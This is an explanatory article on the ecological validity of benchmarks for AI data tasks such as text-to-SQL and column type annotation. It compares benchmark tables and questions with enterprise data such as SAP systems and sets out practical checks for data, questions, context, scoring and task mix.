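# Do Benchmarks for Data Tasks Represent Real Workloads? How to Check, and What Ecological Validity Requires

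## Data-task benchmarks and the meaning of ecological validity

A data task is a piece of work on tables or databases, such as answering a question with a query, labelling columns, finding errors, matching records, predicting values or editing a spreadsheet. Developers compare the AI systems that do this work using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tables and questions with an answer key. Buyers usually see a system's benchmark score long before they see how it behaves on their own data. How useful the score is depends largely on how closely the benchmark resembles the buyer's workload, meaning the actual mix of requests, data and conditions the system will face. Researchers call this resemblance ecological validity, a term from psychology, where it originally had a different meaning.

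In column type annotation, a system receives a column of values such as "12 Elm Street" and "4 Mill Lane" and assigns it a meaning, here "address". The header may not be enough to determine the meaning. Khatiwada, Kokel and colleagues point out in *TabSketchFM* (2024) that a column headed Age means something different in a table of people than in a table of buildings. Data cleaning includes noticing that a customer's age cannot be 430. Record matching means deciding whether "IBM Corp." and "International Business Machines" are the same firm. A join links two tables through a column they share, such as a customer list and an email campaign log, so that an analyst can count how many recipients bought the product. Tabular prediction estimates a value nobody has recorded yet, such as whether a borrower will repay. In a spreadsheet, a user may ask the system to "add each region's share of total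 sales", and the system has to write the formula.

Xing, He and colleagues (2025), in *MMTU*, gathered 25 tasks from two decades of computer science research and noted that researchers had not used most of them to test general-purpose AI models. Testing had focused on answering questions about tables and on text-to-SQL, which turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language.

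### One test item, from question to score

*Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) introduced WikiSQL, an early large text-to-SQL benchmark, and includes this example from it. Its table lists college players drafted by Canadian Football League teams.

| Pick # | CFL Team | Player | Position | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Hamilton Tiger-Cats | Connor Healy | DB | Wilfrid Laurier |
| 28 | Calgary Stampeders | Anthony Forgone | OL | York |
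| 29 | Ottawa Renegades | L.P. Ladouceur | DT | California |
| 30 | Toronto Argonauts | Frank Hoffman | DL | York |

The question is "How many CFL teams are from York College?" The system receives the question and the column names and has to write a query. The benchmark's gold answer, the one it counts as correct, is in standard SQL:

```
SELECT COUNT("CFL Team") FROM CFLDraft WHERE College = 'York'
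```

A scoring program runs the gold query, which returns 2, and then the system's query. If that also returns 2, the system gets the point. Execution accuracy is the share of points over the whole test:

Acc_ex = N_ex / N

Here N is the number of questions and N_ex the number for which the system's query returns the gold result.

A wrong query can be marked correct because it happens to return the right answer. On these four rows, for example, counting the picks numbered above 28 also gives 2. Zhong and colleagues knew of this problem and reported a stricter measure alongside execution accuracy, the share of queries whose text matches the gold query exactly. That measure rejects some correct queries, because "male and over 18" and "over 18 and male" select the same people but only one of them matches the gold query. Their system scored 59.4% on execution and 48.3% on exact text. The eleven-point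 gap includes both lucky matches and harmless rewordings, and the two scores aren't enough to tell how many there are of each.

The item is also oddly worded. The table lists players' colleges, and a football fan wouldn't describe a team as "from York College". The wording probably comes from how the item was made. A program generated a random SQL query, a template turned it into a stilted question, a crowd worker paraphrased the question, and two more workers checked that the paraphrase kept the meaning. If one team had drafted two York players, the gold query would have counted that team twice, and a system that counted each team once would have been marked wrong.

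### Where the test tables come from

WikiSQL's 24,241 tables come from Wikipedia. Web tables are attractive for benchmarks because they are public and numerous, cover many subjects, and already contain real values. Khatiwada and colleagues put one collection, the WDC Web Table corpus, at about 233 million tables. Researchers on column labelling often use VizNet, a large collection of tables gathered online, and GitTables draws on files from GitHub. Kaggle, a site where people share datasets, supplies whole databases, such as the eight in the text-to-SQL benchmark KaggleDBQA.

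Khatiwada and colleagues object that the tables in VizNet and GitTables have fewer rows and columns than a company's and do not represent a company's store of data. This difference is expected, because a Wikipedia table is meant for people to read on a page, which keeps it short and its headers plain, while a billing table is meant for software to write to. Web tables still make up 74.9% of the 61,763 tables in MMTU, even though its creators chose its tasks with professional users in mind. Tables from relational databases (sets of linked tables) make up 17.7% and spreadsheets 7.4%.

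Wikipedia tables stand alone, so they can't be used to test queries across linked tables. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) was built to test such queries. Companies run on linked databases, but the team found that hardly any are public, so they assembled 200 themselves. About 70 came from college courses, SQL tutorials, textbooks and data files online. About 40 began as bare schemas (descriptions of a database's tables, columns and the links between them), which the team filled with values from an online tool and then corrected by hand. The remaining 90 are groups of WikiSQL tables that the team linked together. Roughly 130 of the 200 therefore took shape for the benchmark, though 90 of those hold Wikipedia's data. Later papers tend to describe the databases as student work, and *ScienceBenchmark* (Zhang, Deriu and colleagues, 2023) states that students created most of them for the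 benchmark. In *Spider*'s own account, the eleven students wrote the questions and the SQL, which took about 1,000 hours. Building by hand let the team make sure that every table appeared in some query and that the queries covered all the common SQL patterns.

The online tool that filled those 40 schemas is a small example of generating data by program. Programs can produce tables and questions in any quantity without exposing anyone's private records. They can also supply the answers, because a program that writes a question from a template already has the query that answers it. But generated values contain only the patterns that somebody thought to include. Xing and colleagues excluded synthetic tables from MMTU to keep it realistic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that 47.5% used synthetic examples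 to increase their size.

In the same review, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily available datasets, and a further 27.0% took some of them that way. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers' example of such a task is writing a correct SQL query from a question and a database structure. People do this for a living, so the task is real, but the football item is also an instance of it, so the label should be read with care.

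### A term that changed its meaning

Ecological validity began as a statistic about perception. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, used the term for the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates, not for how lifelike an experiment is. For example, objects placed higher in a photograph tend to be farther away, and a preliminary study he cited put the ecological validity of this cue at about 0.6.

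Brunswik had another name for that, representative design, and his argument for it applies to benchmarks almost unchanged. He complained that psychologists kept a double standard, sampling their subjects with care but then showing them a handful of objects picked for convenience. One study of whether people can read intelligence from a photograph had 274 judges and 12 photographs. That is enough judges to support a conclusion about people in general, but the photographs support very little about faces in general. Brunswik wanted experimenters to sample situations the way they sampled people. When he did this himself, for a survey of how well people judge the size of objects, he used 93 situations and essentially one observer, and he admitted that the work had taken an almost inordinate amount of time. In *Representative Design*, his follower Hammond (1998) reduced the principle to the rule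 that results generalise only to the kinds of circumstances and objects that the experimenter sampled.

By this rule, a benchmark's question count is often the wrong number to look at. Spider has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. For someone with their own database, the relevant sample size is 200, and nobody drew those databases from a defined population. ScienceBenchmark has an even smaller sample, with three databases.

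Psychologists later conflated the two ideas. Hammond complained that they had begun to say "ecological validity" when they meant representativeness, and that they backed the claim with a vague appeal to "real life". *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces the same change and objects that researchers use the term to dismiss experiments without saying what they mean by it. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is less critical of the change. It says that ideas evolve and that a change of meaning does no harm by itself, but it agrees that people treat ecological validity as a box to tick or use the term to attack research.

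It reached language interfaces in the newer sense. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, treat ecological validity as a special case of external validity, which is the question of whether a finding holds outside its own study. The special case is whether it holds in naturally occurring situations. Their ideal procedure has four steps:

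1. Find people who would benefit from a language interface for some task.
2. Record them using a simulated one, with a hidden human doing the system's job.
3. Train a model on the recordings.
4. Let the same sort of people judge the result.

They then list five ways in which benchmarks depart from this: synthetic language, artificial tasks, no involvement of prospective users, scripts that prime the wording, and interaction limited to a single question. They cite Spider as an example of a benchmark made without prospective users. The students who wrote its questions were not seeking information, and some questions read like SQL translated word for word, such as one asking which customers have "bought product 'food' at least once".

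The newer sense is now the usual one in AI. Malaviya (2025), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Evaluations of Language Models*, even cites Brunswik for it, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses "ecologically valid" for benchmarks that reflect how messy and often ambiguous professional work is. There is little point in resisting this, but the critics' practical advice is sound. Holleman and colleagues give the most useful version, which is to name the particular context and stop appealing to "the real world". A text-to-SQL benchmark built on course databases with tidy column names may be a fair test for a tool that teaches SQL to undergraduates but a poor one for a tool used in a hospital's billing office.

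### Five things that have to match

For data tasks, ecological validity is the degree to which a test matches the conditions of a stated use. Five parts of the test can each match or fail to match, independently of the others.

1. The data. The test tables should resemble the working ones in size, naming, errors and links. Spider's makers rewrote abbreviated column names, turning "stu_id" into "student id", so that systems faced only the problem of meaning. In the astronomy database that Zhang and colleagues used, a galaxy's redshift sits in a column called "z" and one of its sky coordinates in "ra".

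2. The questions. They should be ones that people with a need would ask, in the words they would use. Yu and colleagues left out "What is the most popular class at University X?" because "popular" might refer to ratings or to enrolment. They also left out requests such as listing the employees who "report to John", since a system would have to connect reporting with the manager column. They did this deliberately, to isolate one difficulty at a time, and they acknowledged that ambiguous questions occur in practice. An office produces questions like these every day.

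3. The supplied context. This is everything the system receives besides the question, such as the schema, documentation, sample values and earlier turns of the conversation. In Spider's original task, each question came with a list of the values the query would need, and the system only had to put them in the right places. ScienceBenchmark's astronomy database had tables with as many as 804 columns, and the team cut it to 61 columns in all because the language model could not take in more. Someone with the full database would have to make that selection too, or find a system that can.

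4. The scoring. The rule should reward what the user would accept and penalise what would do damage. Strict execution accuracy gives full marks to a lucky query and none to one that returns the right customers with an extra column. A demand for one correct answer also narrows what a benchmark can cover. Xing and colleagues left out table summarisation for this reason, and acknowledged that users care about it.

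5. The mix of tasks. An overall score is a weighted average, and the weights belong to the benchmark. Suppose a system gets 90% of simple lookups right and 40% of joins. On a test with 80% lookups it scores 80%; for a team whose requests are 80% joins, it will be right half the time. Both figures are honest. MMTU has 3,513 spreadsheet-formula questions and 2,489 SQL questions, and these proportions reflect which datasets researchers had published, with a cap of 1,000 questions from each. No office works to those proportions.

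A benchmark can pair real data with artificial questions. WikiSQL, for example, uses real tables, but its questions were first generated from templates. The same mismatch occurs when a vendor demonstrates a system on the customer's own database with questions the vendor's engineers made up.

### Resemblance and prediction

A benchmark that matches a company's workload on all five counts may still not predict how well systems will perform in use. How well its scores do so is its predictive validity. Someone can judge ecological validity before running any system, by comparing the benchmark with the company's tables and request log. Judging predictive validity requires putting systems to work, measuring how they do, and comparing the results with their earlier scores. Only 31.2% of the articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues took even a step in this direction, by comparing their benchmark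 with a more realistic setting.

The two often go together. During the Second World War, medical examiners tested recruits' depth perception by having them line up two or three rods at equal distance, with almost no cue except the difference between the two eyes' views. According to Brunswik, the results bore no appreciable relation to how well flyers judged depth when landing a plane, where quite different cues are available. He thought this was to be expected. But he added that statistical evidence must take precedence over likeness between test and task, and that the evidence may favour a test that looks unrelated to the job.

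The same qualification applies to data tasks. Suppose three text-to-SQL systems score 92%, 85% and 70% on an artificial benchmark made wholly from templates, and 61%, 48% and 30% on a company's own questions. The benchmark greatly overestimates the systems' accuracy on the company's questions, but it ranks them in the same order, so the rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far two orderings agree, is 1. The company could use this benchmark to choose among the three systems, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough.

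A benchmark can also use real questions and real data and still rank systems wrongly. Suppose a company takes 100 questions from its own request log and runs them on its own database, and an outside contractor writes the gold queries. The contractor does not know that the sales table stores refunds as negative sales, and so gets 30 of the 100 wrong. A system that handles every question correctly scores 70%. A rival that answers 60 of the other 70 correctly, and makes the contractor's mistake on 25 of the 30, scores 85% despite being worse. These numbers are invented, but faulty benchmark questions and answers are fairly common. When Xing and colleagues had an AI model check the questions they had collected from published datasets, it flagged about 8% as ambiguous or wrongly answered.

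## Comparing a benchmark's tables and databases with working ones

Of the five things that have to match, the data is the easiest to check, because the check needs no AI system. Someone with read access to the working database and a copy of the benchmark can do most of it with a few dozen queries:

1. Draw a sample of tables from each side.
2. Measure the same properties on both samples with the same script.
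3. Compare typical and extreme values, such as the median and the 95th percentile, and list the largest gaps.
4. Find out which of those gaps lower a system's accuracy by changing one property at a time.

The working sample should favour the tables that people's requests touch. A random sample would instead show what the system stores. Many large companies use SAP's software for accounts, stock and sales, and one customer's system can hold thousands of tables. For a study of language models, *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues (2025) chose 100 of them by asking SAP's experts which were most widely used.

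| Property | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Size | Tables and columns per database; columns and rows per table |
| Text | Share of columns whose values are text, whatever type the database declares |
| Names | Share of column names that a newcomer could read without a glossary |
| Codes and IDs | Share of text columns that hold invoice numbers, status codes and the like |
| Missing values | Share of empty cells, and separately the share holding a default |
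| Links | Share of joins in the query log that the schema does not declare |

Missing values need two counts because SAP tables often contain dummy values such as 00000 where there is no real value. For a shipping date that a database keeps as eight digits, the query could be:

```
SELECT AVG(CASE WHEN ship_date IS NULL THEN 1.0 ELSE 0 END) AS empty,
       AVG(CASE WHEN ship_date = '00000000' THEN 1.0 ELSE 0 END) AS defaulted
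FROM orders
```

A script that checks only for empty cells would count a shipping-date column as complete even if a third of its dates were placeholders for orders that had never shipped. Listing the most common value in each column reveals undocumented defaults. For example, if 30% of customers are recorded as born on 1 January 1900, that date is a placeholder.

Links between tables take more work to compare. A foreign key declares such a link, for example that customer_id in the orders table refers to id in the customers table. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Spider 2.0*, a successor to Spider with far larger databases, that databases on Google's BigQuery often declare no foreign keys. A system then has to guess from names and descriptions which columns to join, and wrong joins made up 8.3% of the errors they analysed.

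Using the same script on both sides matters because differences in method can change the results. *LLMs for Data Engineering on Enterprise Data* (Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 100 SAP tables with almost identical dimensions, reported that 86% of the columns were non-numerical, while the 2025 study reports 55%. The earlier study took each SAP column's type from the database's declaration but judged the public tables by their values, and SAP often declares codes as text even when they consist of digits. The later study judged both sides by their values. Published row counts can also differ in their units. Lei and colleagues give 280,000 rows per database for KaggleDBQA, whereas Zhang and colleagues give 280,000 per table and 595,000 per database.

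### Sizes in benchmarks and in use

Zhang and colleagues counted the contents of Spider, KaggleDBQA and BIRD, a later text-to-SQL benchmark with larger databases than Spider's, and compared the counts with those for their own three scientific databases.

| Database | Tables | Columns | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (average) | 3.5 | 23 | 8,600 |
| KaggleDBQA (average) | 2.1 | 22 | 595,000 |
| BIRD (average) | 7.5 | 55 | 4.5 million |
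| ScienceBenchmark, EU research projects | 19 | 82 | 671,000 |
| ScienceBenchmark, astronomy | 6 | 61 | 86 million |
| ScienceBenchmark, cancer research | 25 | 106 | 65 million |

Spider 2.0's 213 databases are much larger, averaging about 744 columns and 5.3 billion rows. (The paper's introduction gives 812 columns, which is the average for a variant that runs entirely on Snowflake, a commercial cloud database.) But Lei and colleagues included only databases with more than 200 columns or a nested structure, meaning columns whose cells contain lists or whole records. Google Analytics, for example, creates a new table of website events every day and stores the details of each event in nested columns. Many companies have such databases, but because of this filter, the average can't show how large a typical company's database is.

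The best published profile of single tables is in Bodensohn and colleagues' 2025 study, which compares the SAP sample with four public collections that researchers use for column type annotation. Each pair of figures gives the median and the 95th percentile.

| Collection | Columns | Rows | Empty cells | Non-numerical columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTables-TURL | 1 / 3 | 8 / 43 | 12% | 100% |
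| SOTAB | 7 / 17 | 33 / 721 | 8% | 85% |
| GitTablesCTA | 12 / 33 | 25 / 263 | 12% | 33% |
| SportsTables | 21 / 31 | 32 / 924 | 7% | 16% |
| SAP | 46 / 343 | 473,038 / 50.8 million | 43% | 55% |

Working data can also be small. In *Get Real*, Vogelsgesang, Haubenschild and colleagues (2018) examined about 62,000 workbooks on Tableau Public, a free site where people publish charts and the data behind them. Most workbooks held fewer than 1,000 rows, and only about 600 held more than a million. The team compared them with TPC-H and TPC-DS, the database industry's standard speed tests, which include tables of hundreds of thousands of rows even at their smallest setting.

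The contents also differed. TPC-H's carefully engineered schema links its tables by whole numbers. In the workbooks, 48.8% of values were text, including dates, fiscal years such as "2017/18" and yes-or-no answers. More than 60% of the one-character strings were 0 or 1. Often a few bad entries, such as a date with a backslash instead of a slash, had forced a whole column to be stored as text.

The team warned that a free service with a size limit attracts small and toy datasets, and that paying customers' workbooks will be larger. The study was about speed, so it has no accuracy figures for AI systems, but the untidiness affects them too. For example, a query that asks for orders after '2024-01-01' will run without an error on a text column with mixed date formats and return the wrong rows. Anyone without working tables to profile can use Ghita's (2018) *Public_bi_benchmark*, which contains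 the data and queries of 46 of the biggest workbooks but no smaller ones.

### Which gaps cost accuracy

The largest difference between benchmark tables and working ones doesn't necessarily lower scores the most. The median SAP table has over 14,000 times as many rows as the median table in any of the public collections, but this difference can't have directly lowered any score in Bodensohn and colleagues' main experiment, because each prompt contained only three randomly chosen rows per table.

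The experiment was on column type annotation. Each prompt also contained a list of permitted types and one worked example. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the columns of a given type that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The team computed this for each type and averaged the results, giving common types more weight. It tested four language models from 2024, with and without the table and column names in the prompt. These are the scores of the two strongest:

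| Model and prompt | GitTablesCTA | SportsTables | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, names shown | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, names hidden | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names shown | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names hidden | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

The 0.99 is unimpressive because the types in the public collections come directly from the column names, so a prompt that includes the names contains the answers. The comparison is fairer with the names hidden, and the SAP scores are then close to zero.

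The team then altered the SAP tables. Keeping only a random subset of the columns raised the scores, and the narrower the table, the better the models did. Emptying cells lowered the scores when the column names were hidden. When the names were shown, F1 stayed almost constant even with every cell empty, so the models must have been relying on the names and taking very little from the data. On this task, then, the 43% of cells that were empty did little to lower the scores, while the tables' width lowered them considerably, as did, probably, headers such as STLTY and BZUEI.

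Part of the drop in scores on wide tables comes from how people use the model. GPT-4o scored 0.27 when it labelled a whole table at once, 0.46 when it received ten columns at a time, and 0.52 when it labelled one named column at a time with the full table in view. The last method cost $53.85 for the 100 tables, compared with $4.37 for the first.

Two further differences lowered the scores, and neither would appear in a profile of the tables alone. The first was the number of types to choose from. GPT-4o scored 0.25 with about 200 types and 0.10 with all 5,089 types in the SAP system. The second was the presence of columns that customers had added themselves, on which it scored 0.03. The team came across thousands of customer-defined tables in SAP systems and found that some customers also reuse standard columns for their own purposes.

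Spreading one business object over several tables also lowered the models' scores. They had to decide whether a payment settled an invoice, on 2,000 pairs modelled on SAP data. With clean, one-to-one pairs in a single table, all four models scored 0.97 or more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 0.89 when the team added typical errors such as missing digits, and to 0.86 when one payment could cover several invoices. It fell to 0.58 when the team changed only the layout, splitting the details of each invoice across separate tables as SAP does.

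Row count matters when the model has to read all the rows. The team asked OpenAI's o1 to merge two companies' customer lists in a single step. Its accuracy dropped sharply as the number of customers grew from 50, and at 300 it declined the task. A text-to-SQL system largely avoids this problem because the database reads the rows.

The Goby benchmark is the other well-known test of column type annotation on private data. Professional developers wrote over a thousand small programs for event promotion, each of which turned a website or data feed about concerts, shows and similar events into a table. The 1,187 resulting tables average 3,405 rows and 20 columns, compared with an average of 3 columns in VizNet tables.

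In *Making LLMs Work for Enterprise Data Tasks*, Demiralp, Wenz and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 choose among 34 types for each Goby column. It scored an F1 of 0.71, which they described as about 10% below published results on public data. *Mind the Data Gap* (Kayali, Wenz and colleagues, 2024), a fuller account, compares the same 0.71 with 0.89 on VizNet, a gap of 0.18.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the tables. The VizNet score comes from an earlier paper, and differences in set-up can change scores on public tables by more than the gap. *LakeHopper* (2026) reports F1 below 0.5 for prompted language models on VizNet, and even GPT-5.1 gave 14.3% of the columns a type that was not on the list. Another possible explanation for the gap is that the models were trained on the public tables. Kayali and colleagues thought a real difference in the data was more likely, because in earlier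 work scores had hardly changed on similar tables published after the training cut-off.

They also tried to close the gap by having the model organise the types into a hierarchy. The model looked at five sample values from each column and added a new type to its list whenever none of the existing ones fitted, stopping once five tables in a row had added nothing. It then grouped the types under broader headings. When the annotation prompt contained the whole tree, so that the model could choose a path such as "contact details, phone number", F1 rose to 0.85. Some of the gain may come from lenient marking, because an answer counted as correct if it sat directly under the same heading as the right one, so "city" could pass for "postcode". That would be acceptable in a catalogue of what a company holds, but not in a program that has to load postcodes into the postcode field.

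There is also good evidence that names matter in text-to-SQL. *Automatic Prompt Engineering with No Task Cues and No Tuning* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of Spider's column names are abbreviated, and that earlier researchers saw accuracy on Spider fall by more than ten points after simple changes of this kind to the names. *SQLMorph* (2026) grades names on a three-level scale of naturalness and rates about 80% of those in BIRD's development set as most natural. *KaggleDBQA* (2021) instead expanded names such as "t_fed_rev" to "total federal revenue" and added column descriptions, which together improved accuracy by 5%.

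Codes inside columns cause similar problems. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) describes a question about how many compounds are carcinogenic, in a database that records this as a plus or minus sign in a column called "label". The system got the query wrong, but got it right once the column was called "carcinogenic_flag".

*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) gives a good example of the fourth step of the procedure. It uses copies of 30 databases in which every table and column has a meaningless name, such as t_8e107 or c_06e4c, and the data is unchanged. If a system scores lower on the copies, the names are the reason, because the system can no longer either read them or recognise a schema from its training. The copying needs care, as 213 of the 2,312 written descriptions in the first version still mentioned the old names and a second version had to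 be made. A company can test any property in its profile the same way, by moving a benchmark towards the company's own value for that property and measuring how far its system's score falls.

### When size stands in for difficulty

Spider 2.0 is usually cited as evidence that AI systems do badly on large databases. Lei and colleagues built its 632 tasks from long queries in tutorials, forums and real projects, which they rewrote so that models could not simply recall the originals. In the full version, an agent (a language model that runs queries and commands in a loop until it has an answer) receives the question, access to the database and often a folder of project files. The best agent, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 21.3% of the tasks. The paper compares this with 91.2% on the original Spider and 73.0% on BIRD.

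Those two scores came from different methods built on GPT-4. The paper also reports results for a single method, DAIL-SQL with GPT-4o, which scored 86.6% on Spider, 57.4% on BIRD and 5.68% on a version of Spider 2.0 that requires only a query. Later systems have far exceeded all these scores, but people still cite the drop from one benchmark to the next.

Database size may not explain the whole pattern, because much else changes between these benchmarks. Spider's gold queries average 18.5 tokens (counted by splitting at spaces) and BIRD's 30.9. Spider 2.0's average 148, partly because the team kept only queries longer than 50 tokens. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) nevertheless treats the pattern roughly as a curve against database size. It extends the series to near 0% on BEAVER, a benchmark built on private company databases, and reports that the collapse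 "correlates directly with schema complexity".

Differences within Spider 2.0 are more informative, since nearly all its databases are large. On the query-only version, the o1-preview agent solved 34% of the tasks with short gold queries and 15% of those with long ones. In the full version, success was 27% where the data had no nested columns and 10% where it did. When the Spider 2.0 team ran the same 180 questions on two database products, success was 12.8% on BigQuery and 6.6% on Snowflake. The number of joins showed no clear relation to success, which the team attributed to all the tasks already being complex.

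The profile should also include the query language. Bodensohn and colleagues tested four models on SIGNAL, an SAP language that looks much like SQL. Even with the manual in the prompt, the best model got 35% of requests right. Many of GPT-4o's syntax errors came from using ordinary SQL that SIGNAL does not accept.

Small databases can be hard too. The three in ScienceBenchmark have between 61 and 106 columns, not far from BIRD's average, yet systems that scored above 82% on Spider reached only 25 to 60% on them. The difficulty came from the subject matter. For example, to find galaxies where the difference between two brightness measurements is below 2.22, a system has to know to subtract a column called "r" from a column called "u". "Show biomarkers for breast cancer" sounds simple but needs several tables and filters. So if a company has 60 columns full of its own abbreviations, its database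 may still be hard, even though it is closer in size to BIRD's than to Spider 2.0's.

Most of the 62,000 Tableau workbooks have fewer than 1,000 rows, but the largest 600 or so contain at least 600 million rows in total, so the average is at least about 10,000. Comparing averages can therefore mislead, because a benchmark in which every table had 10,000 rows could match the average and still resemble very few of the workbooks.

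Query sizes also have a long tail. The largest query that Vogelsgesang and colleagues recorded was 6.7 megabytes of text, while the longest in TPC-H is about 1.4 kilobytes. The 6.7-megabyte query ran on a dataset of only 41,000 rows and contained no joins. Nearly all its complexity was in calculations on numbers stored as text, so it would have looked easy in a profile limited to row counts and joins.

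A benchmark whose tables all had 46 columns would match the SAP median, but one SAP table in twenty has 343 columns or more, and the models did worst on wide tables. These few tables could still account for much of the workload if they are queried often. Recomputing the percentiles with each table weighted by the number of requests that use it would show whether they do.

That weighting depends on the query log, which is itself biased. Marcus, Tao and colleagues, in *Survivorship Bias in Industrial Database Workloads*, argue that a log records what people could run on a given system, not always what they wanted to run. On one data platform, about 2% of customers used a type of query that totals figures by year, month and day at once. After a summer intern made such queries much faster, the share rose to about 6% within 16 weeks. Some of the rise may have come from people reading about the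 feature in the release notes, and this was one feature on one platform. But a company that samples its tables from the log will miss those that are too awkward to query today, which may be the ones it wants an AI system for. Asking a few analysts which questions they have given up on would help to identify these tables.

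## Checking the questions and the context a system is given

A benchmark whose tables look like a company's can still contain questions that nobody at the company would ask. The quickest check is to find out how its makers collected the questions, which the benchmark's paper usually states. Some teams collect questions first, then have someone write a query that answers each one. Others start from queries and have someone describe each one in words. The choice affects the wording of every question.

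### Question first or query first

Suppose an annotator receives this query on a staff database and has to put it into words:

```
SELECT department, COUNT(*) AS hires
FROM employees
WHERE hire_date >= '2026-01-01'
GROUP BY department
ORDER BY hires DESC
LIMIT 5
```

The annotator might write "Which five departments have hired the most employees since 1 January 2026, and how many did each hire?" In this question, the query's limit becomes "five", its filter becomes "since 1 January 2026" and its count becomes "how many". The annotator can hardly leave any of these out, because a colleague checking the pair would report that the question and query don't match.

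A manager who wanted the same information would more likely ask, "Which teams are growing?" She doesn't specify a period, how many teams to list, whether departures count against new hires, or whether a "team" is a department. A system that handles the annotator's sentence can turn precise English into SQL, but to answer the manager it must first settle those four things or ask her about them.

Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig (2026), in *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*, sorted the main benchmarks by which was written first, the question or the SQL query. The query came first in WikiSQL, Spider 2.0 and BEAVER, and BEAVER's team used a language model to help with the descriptions. The question came first in BIRD and KaggleDBQA. For Spider, students wrote the question and query together, which the researchers consider little better than writing the query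 first, since the students already had the SQL in mind.

Query-first collection does guarantee that every question has an answer, and the query may be one that somebody really needed, like those that Spider 2.0's team took from working projects. The SQL is then realistic even though the question's wording isn't. Question-first collection tends to lose the questions that the query writer couldn't translate into SQL, because nobody can score a question without a gold query. The questions that remain are tidier than the ones people asked.

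### What people ask without seeing the schema

Dörschner and colleagues wanted to know how people phrase questions when they aren't thinking about translating them into SQL. They recruited 80 students from a university course on information management and gave each a short, plain-language description of one of two databases, which held either a company's employee records or scientific publications. The description of the publications database listed contents such as titles, authors, journals and citations, but not the layout of the tables. The students then worked through three problems, such as deciding which researchers to collaborate with. They could put up to ten questions to the database per problem and typically entered two.

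This produced 887 questions averaging 9.74 words. About 81% had a simple clause structure, and 17.5% were ungrammatical, even with most punctuation and capitalization errors ignored. The researchers point out that questions in Spider and BIRD average well over ten words. That comparison is shaky because the students wrote in German, where many compound nouns are single words.

The researchers then sorted the questions by whether one SQL query could answer them as asked. Only 321 (36%) passed. Another 434 (49%) were ambiguous, meaning that several queries with different results would each have been defensible. For the remaining 132 (15%), the researchers could not write any query that would work on the database. They also labelled what was wrong, and some questions received more than one label. These were the most frequent labels:

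| Problem | Times labelled | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 166 | "Which journal has publications that match my keywords?" |
| Unclear which columns to return | 139 | "Which publications were released in 2025?" |
| Vague filter | 137 | "How many old and new employees are there (date of hire)?" |
| Refers to data that isn't there | 111 | "Which author has the best average reader rating?" |
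| Undefined concept | 45 | "Which journals are scientific?" |
| Request that no query can meet | 35 | "What is my personal worth?" |

The 36% depends partly on a strict rule about columns. The question about publications from 2025 counts as ambiguous because the student didn't say whether to return titles, journals or both, but most people would be content with a list of titles. If a scorer accepted any sensible choice of columns, the share of answerable questions would rise to 52% at most (321 plus 139, out of 887). Some of the missing context also comes from the set-up, as the researchers acknowledge. A student who writes "my keywords" in a questionnaire is imagining a system that can identify the user, and a company's system may well be able to. About one question in eight referred to data missing from the database, which is harder to attribute to the set-up because the students had read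 a list of what the database contained.

Learning SQL did not raise the share of questions that a single query could answer. That share was 36.5% for questions collected before the course covered SQL and 35.6% for those collected four weeks later, after the SQL lectures.

The students also copied the vocabulary of the description. The researchers had deliberately used "Führungskraft" for a manager, although "Manager" or "Abteilungsleiter" would be more common in everyday German, and about 85% of the students' references to managers used "Führungskraft". The same may have happened in benchmarks such as KaggleDBQA, where question writers saw descriptions instead of column names so that the names would not turn up in the questions. Dörschner and colleagues suggest dividing the writers into groups and describing the database differently to each.

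The study's participants were students with imaginary problems, and about two thirds of those in the first round already knew something about databases. The questionnaire returned no answers, so participants could not rephrase a question after a strange result or learn over time what the system could do, as users of a real system do. The study goes too far in presenting its findings as evidence about "real-world" questions. Its list of problems will probably apply in an office better than its percentages will.

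A company can replace the percentages with its own in an afternoon or two:

1. Take 100 requests exactly as people typed them, from emails, chat messages and tickets to the analysts.
2. Have two analysts separately mark each one as answerable by a single query, open to several readings, or impossible with the data available.
3. Mark 100 benchmark questions in the same way.
4. In both samples, count the words per question and the share of questions that contain a column name word for word.

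Two analysts are better than one because the marking involves judgement and their disagreements are also informative. If half the requests are open to several readings and none of the benchmark questions are, the benchmark score applies at best to the other half of the work.

### Questions from working systems

Researchers have also collected questions from people who wanted the answers. *Text-to-SQL in the Wild* (Hazoom, Malik and Bogin, 2021) introduced SEDE, a dataset built from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Users can write SQL queries on the sites' public data and give each query a title. Fürst, Kosten and colleagues (2025) built FootballDB from questions that people typed into a live system about the football World Cup. Dörschner and colleagues cite SEDE for the hidden assumptions in its queries and FootballDB for how often real questions contain spelling and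 grammar mistakes. SEDE is query-first in a sense, since users title queries that already exist, but no checker required the titles to be complete. A query titled "most active users" could exclude everyone who joined last month, with no mention of this in the title.

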